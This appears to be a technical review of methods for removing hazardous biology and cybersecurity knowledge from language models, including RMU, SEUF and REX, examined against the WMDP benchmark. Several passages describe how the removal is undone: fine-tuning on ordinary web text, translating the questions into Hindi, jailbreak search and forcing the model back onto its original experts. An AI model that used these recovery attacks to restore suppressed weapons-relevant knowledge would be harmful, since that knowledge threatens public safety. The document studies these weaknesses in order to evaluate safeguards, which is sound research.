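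Because publishing questions about actual weapons would help attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it. During the review, experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

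RMU trains a model to scramble its own activations on hazardous text. Let h(x) be the activation vector at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the same vector in the original model, and u a fixed random direction. The method minimises

‖h(x) − c · u‖² on hazardous text + α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on ordinary text

where c sets how far the activations should move and α how strongly to protect ordinary text. Suppose a virology token has the activation (3, 1), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. Training then pulls the activation towards (6, 8), which has nothing to do with virology, and the later layers receive an input they cannot use. RMU typically changes parameters in only three layers.

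An early version of the method, named CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT as another name for RMU, but CUT used a direction computed from prompts about novices and experts instead of a random one. Linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on the unlearned model's activations identified the right answers only slightly better than chance. On a larger model, Yi-34B, an automated search for jailbreaks needed fewer than 50 steps to succeed against the original model, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps.

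Fine-tuning gave a different result. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) took the Zephyr model that the WMDP researchers had treated with RMU and trained it for 1,000 steps on ordinary web text. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, close to the original model's 66.3%. In most of their experiments, 100 steps were enough. Ordinary web text could hardly have taught the model so much specialised biology so quickly, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

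Even before the fine-tuning, there were signs that the model still had the information. Its score of 14.6% was below chance because it often gave no answer. When it did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time, and translating the questions into Hindi doubled its overall score. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the method teaches the model a filter and leaves the information in place. More recently, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning attacks.

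### Unlearning inside selected experts

In an MoE model, unlearning can also fail because of the router. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2024) applied four common unlearning methods to two MoE models and tracked which experts processed the hazardous text. As training went on, the router sent this text to other experts. Training could not remove the knowledge in the original experts because they no longer processed the text. Instead, training damaged the experts that replaced them, and the models lost much of their general ability.

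Freezing the router did not stop the shift, because training still changed the residual stream that it reads. SEUF therefore adds a penalty that ties the router to a chosen expert:

anchor loss = ‖g − a‖²

Here g is the list of router weights, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. The method chooses the expert with the highest average router weight on a sample of the hazardous text, then trains only that expert and its row in the router. The expert is in a single layer and has 0.06% of the model's parameters.

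| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

SEUF preserved far more general ability than plain RMU. The choice of expert clearly mattered in Qwen1.5-MoE, where altering a random expert lowered the WMDP score less than half as much as altering the selected one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, altering a random expert lowered the score slightly more, so it is doubtful that the selected expert held most of the hazardous knowledge. Altering one expert may instead disrupt how later layers process hazardous text, much as RMU does in dense models.

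Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that SEUF leaves knowledge in the other experts that originally processed the text. They tested for leftover knowledge by forcing the model to use its original experts again. This attack recovered 11% of the knowledge after standard unlearning and 3% after their method, which blocks router updates that would change which experts process ordinary text.

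Yet Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning several experts did more damage than unlearning one. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. Unlearning methods protect general ability by also training on ordinary text, but this protects an expert only when ordinary text reaches it. If an expert runs on 40% of hazardous tokens and 2% of ordinary ones, the pressure to forget has 20 times the weight of the protection. Raising the protection for the whole model would mostly affect experts that already have enough, so their method gives more weight to the ordinary tokens that reach the under-protected experts. On WMDP, it preserved 9% more general ability than the best alternative, with similar forgetting.

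### How REX works

All these methods overwrite parameters that stay in the released model. Jin and colleagues try to avoid this with REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which adds new experts to a trained MoE model, concentrates the hazardous knowledge in them, then deletes those experts before release.

To choose which experts to copy, REX first ranks them by how much more often they run on hazardous text than on general text. This difference, Δ, is the same kind used in the studies of safety experts. An expert that runs on 30% of hazardous tokens and 4% of general ones has a Δ of 26 points, so it is a better candidate than one that runs on 60% and 58%, which has a Δ of only 2 points. REX copies the eight experts with the highest Δ in each layer, together with their rows in the router, and calls the copies target experts. It also scales down the originals, by a factor between 0.3 and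 0.7, so that they compete less for hazardous text. Setting them to zero would have severely damaged general ability.

REX then continues training on both kinds of text, with masks that resemble those of SGTM:

| Text | Experts that may run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | all | target experts and router |
| General | original experts only | original experts and router |

Attention, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. The masks prevent the original experts from learning anything new from hazardous text, but in a trained model those experts already hold hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues expect this knowledge to fade as the experts train only on general text.

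Two further penalties train the router to separate the streams. One looks at z, the share of the router's weight that goes to target experts. For biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

1 · max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

The penalty on hazardous text is zero once target experts get at least 75% of the weight. If they get half, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1.5. The other penalty applies to general text and pushes the logits of target experts below those of the original experts that the router selects. If the lowest logit among those selected experts is 1.0, every target expert's logit should be 0.9 or less. This matters because the mask on general text applies only during training, so the router can choose among all experts when the model is in use.

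On hazardous biology text, the share of weight on target experts rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. For cybersecurity, where the researchers had much less training text, it rose only to 35–47%. Separation was also imperfect on general text, where target experts in Intern-S2 still received 20% of the weight after the biology training.

The developer can now delete the target experts and their router rows. Finally, REX applies RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers to remove hazardous knowledge left after the deletion.

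"Relocating" overstates what REX does in some of these models. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, the learning rate for the target experts was zero, so they remained slightly noisy copies of existing experts and hazardous text trained only the router. In these cases, REX duplicated knowledge and routed hazardous text to the copies, while scaling down the original experts and training them on other text.

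### What the deletion removes

The main comparison is between the cleaned model with its target experts attached and the same model without them.

| Model and subject | WMDP, attached | WMDP, deleted | MMLU, attached | MMLU, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 80.8% | 32.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 61.9% | 29.6% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 71.0% | 33.6% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
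| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 46.5% | 28.2% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 52.8% | 26.3% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 38.9% | 29.4% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

The models mostly kept their general ability, with an exception in Gemma 4, where deleting the cybersecurity experts lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 63.1% to 53.6%. The original model had scored 71.4%.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether deleting any experts would have the same effect. In Intern-S2, before the clean-up, they removed eight random original experts per layer and kept the target experts. WMDP-Bio averaged 78.9% over five random draws, almost the same as the 79.4% with nothing deleted. Deleting the target experts lowered it to 64.3%, and MMLU was about 82% in both cases. The effect therefore depends on which experts the developer deletes. A harder control would delete the eight experts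 with the highest Δ from the original model, to measure how much the copying and training add.

In an ablation on the same model, WMDP-Bio accuracy after deletion (lower is better) was 64.3% with the full procedure and 68.4% with only the gradient mask, which leaves out both the router penalties and the rule that hides target experts from general text. Leaving out just the router penalties gave 70.2%, worse than leaving out both, so the effects of the parts don't simply add up. Each figure comes from one training run, and differences of one or two points on 1,273 questions may be noise.

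### How much of the effect is the clean-up?

A score of 64.3% is still far above chance. In all three models, the RMU clean-up lowered WMDP-Bio more than the deletion did:

| WMDP-Bio | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Deletion only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

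In Qwen3.5, the relocation and deletion account for 20.3 of the 50.8 points, and the clean-up accounts for the other 30.5, or 60%. In Gemma 4, the clean-up accounts for 81%. The clean-up, which Jin and colleagues call "light", takes little training but has a large effect on the score.

This also changes how to interpret the largest effect in the paper, the 48.4 points that Qwen3.5 loses when its target experts are deleted. The paper concludes that the knowledge is stored in those experts, because reattaching them brings the score back to 80.8%. But before the clean-up, the model scored 62.9% without them. The clean-up altered experts in only three of 40 layers, so whatever supported that score in the other 37 layers was still there when the score fell to 32.4%. The target experts, which the clean-up did not alter, may just give hazardous text a way around the scrambled ones. The 18.9-point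 gap before the clean-up (81.8% with the target experts, 62.9% without) is probably a better estimate of what they contribute. Reattaching them in only the three altered layers would test this explanation. If the score rose sharply, most of the knowledge would be elsewhere.

### Does the removal survive fine-tuning?

Jin and colleagues describe REX as the only method that preserves its removal under later training. They fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. On Qwen3.5, WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with a separately tuned version of RMU. They express this as the share of the original removal that remains:

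share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

REX: (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8 ≈ 80%

RMU: (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1 ≈ 13%

The result on Intern-S2 is weaker. There, REX rose from 29.6% to 55.0% and kept only 53%, though RMU kept just 3%.

However, the procedure differed between the two methods. The researchers fine-tuned the RMU model in the form a developer would release. For REX, they reattached the target experts, fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted the experts. This sequence is realistic for a developer, who usually fine-tunes a model before release and can keep the target experts in-house. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and can only fine-tune what is left.

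The paper does include a test of that kind, among its ablations. The researchers fine-tuned the cleaned public version directly, on the same data:

| WMDP-Bio | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, before and after | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned with target experts, then deleted | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| REX, public version fine-tuned directly | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
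| Deletion only, no fine-tuning | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |

With direct fine-tuning, the share kept on Qwen3.5 falls from 80% to 40%. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores end almost exactly where deletion alone had left them. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently undid the clean-up, as it undoes RMU elsewhere, but did not restore what the deletion had removed. Deletion therefore gives lasting protection against this kind of fine-tuning, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

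Jin and colleagues attribute the better result with attached experts to the router. It sends text related to the hazardous subject to the target experts, so what the model learns from that text is deleted with them. This may be part of the reason, but the fine-tuning data contained little such text because the researchers had removed the life-science material. Another possibility is that the complete model already handles biology well through its target experts, so training does little to repair the scrambled experts, and the damage remains when the developer deletes the target experts.

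The three original models scored 51–59% on cybersecurity. With REX, they scored 27.3%, 29.8% and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the experts attached, and about 36% after direct fine-tuning. REX's lead over other methods on cybersecurity can be small. On Gemma 4, the best of the nine alternatives ended at 35.5%.

Neither procedure simulates a determined attacker, who would train the public model on biology, and the paper reports no test that does. Results for other methods suggest that such a test would be much harder to pass. The method proposed in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than competing methods, but remained vulnerable to training on related documents. SGTM's developers ran this kind of attack, and a comparable test of REX would count the biology tokens needed to restore the original score.

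### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Deleting the target experts lowers Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 2.9 points, but the full procedure costs 5.2, because the original model scored 82.4%. More than half of that loss falls on ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the questions:

| Biology version of REX | Biology and health, before | After | Other subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
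| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 70.3% |

A 20-point drop is large enough for a medical student to notice, even though the overall average hides it. Fine-tuning with the target experts attached recovered some of the loss, raising Qwen3.5 to 72.8% on these subjects. The cybersecurity versions lost 15 to 23 points in computer science.

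This damage comes from the deletion in particular. In Intern-S2, the clean-up alone left biology and health at 85.8% and still brought WMDP-Bio down to 33.3%. Before any fine-tuning, RMU therefore looks better, because it removes nearly as much hazardous knowledge with far less collateral damage. But its removal hardly survives fine-tuning. Deletion is more durable, but it seems to remove a good deal of ordinary biology too, which fits the concern that hazardous and general biology overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. Li and colleagues had seen a narrower form of the same problem, since their method preserved college biology but greatly reduced accuracy in virology and computer security.

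The developer can still offer the full model to vetted users. After fine-tuning, the full Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 84.0% for the original model given the same fine-tuning. The same run produced both the full and public versions.

### What a WMDP score leaves open

If a model can recall a share s of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4. By this formula, the original Qwen3.5 can recall 78% of the WMDP-Bio answers, the cleaned public version 10%, and that version after direct fine-tuning 51%. These estimates are rough because models can also do better than chance by eliminating implausible choices. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models could answer some WMDP-Bio questions through such shortcuts, and its stricter version of the test keeps only 868 of the 1,273 questions.

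Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to apply that knowledge. The fine-tuning results weaken the first claim for unlearned models, which can score low even when their knowledge is intact.

The test also shares sources with the text used for removal. REX trains on the document collections that accompany WMDP, and the biology collection consists of papers that the question writers used. A good result may therefore be weak evidence that REX removes dangerous biology those papers leave out. The cybersecurity collection covers its questions less well. *SHRED* (2026) searched the matching collection for longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were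 coincidental. If a method lowers the score on questions that its training text never covered, it may have damaged the model's knowledge of the subject more broadly.

The answer format can even change whether an unlearning method appears to work. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared RMU with NPO, another unlearning method, on WMDP questions in three formats. Both methods lowered the model's success rate when it had to pick an answer. When it had to generate text, RMU still lowered the rate, but NPO raised it. Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether the public model could still explain a dangerous procedure in its own words.
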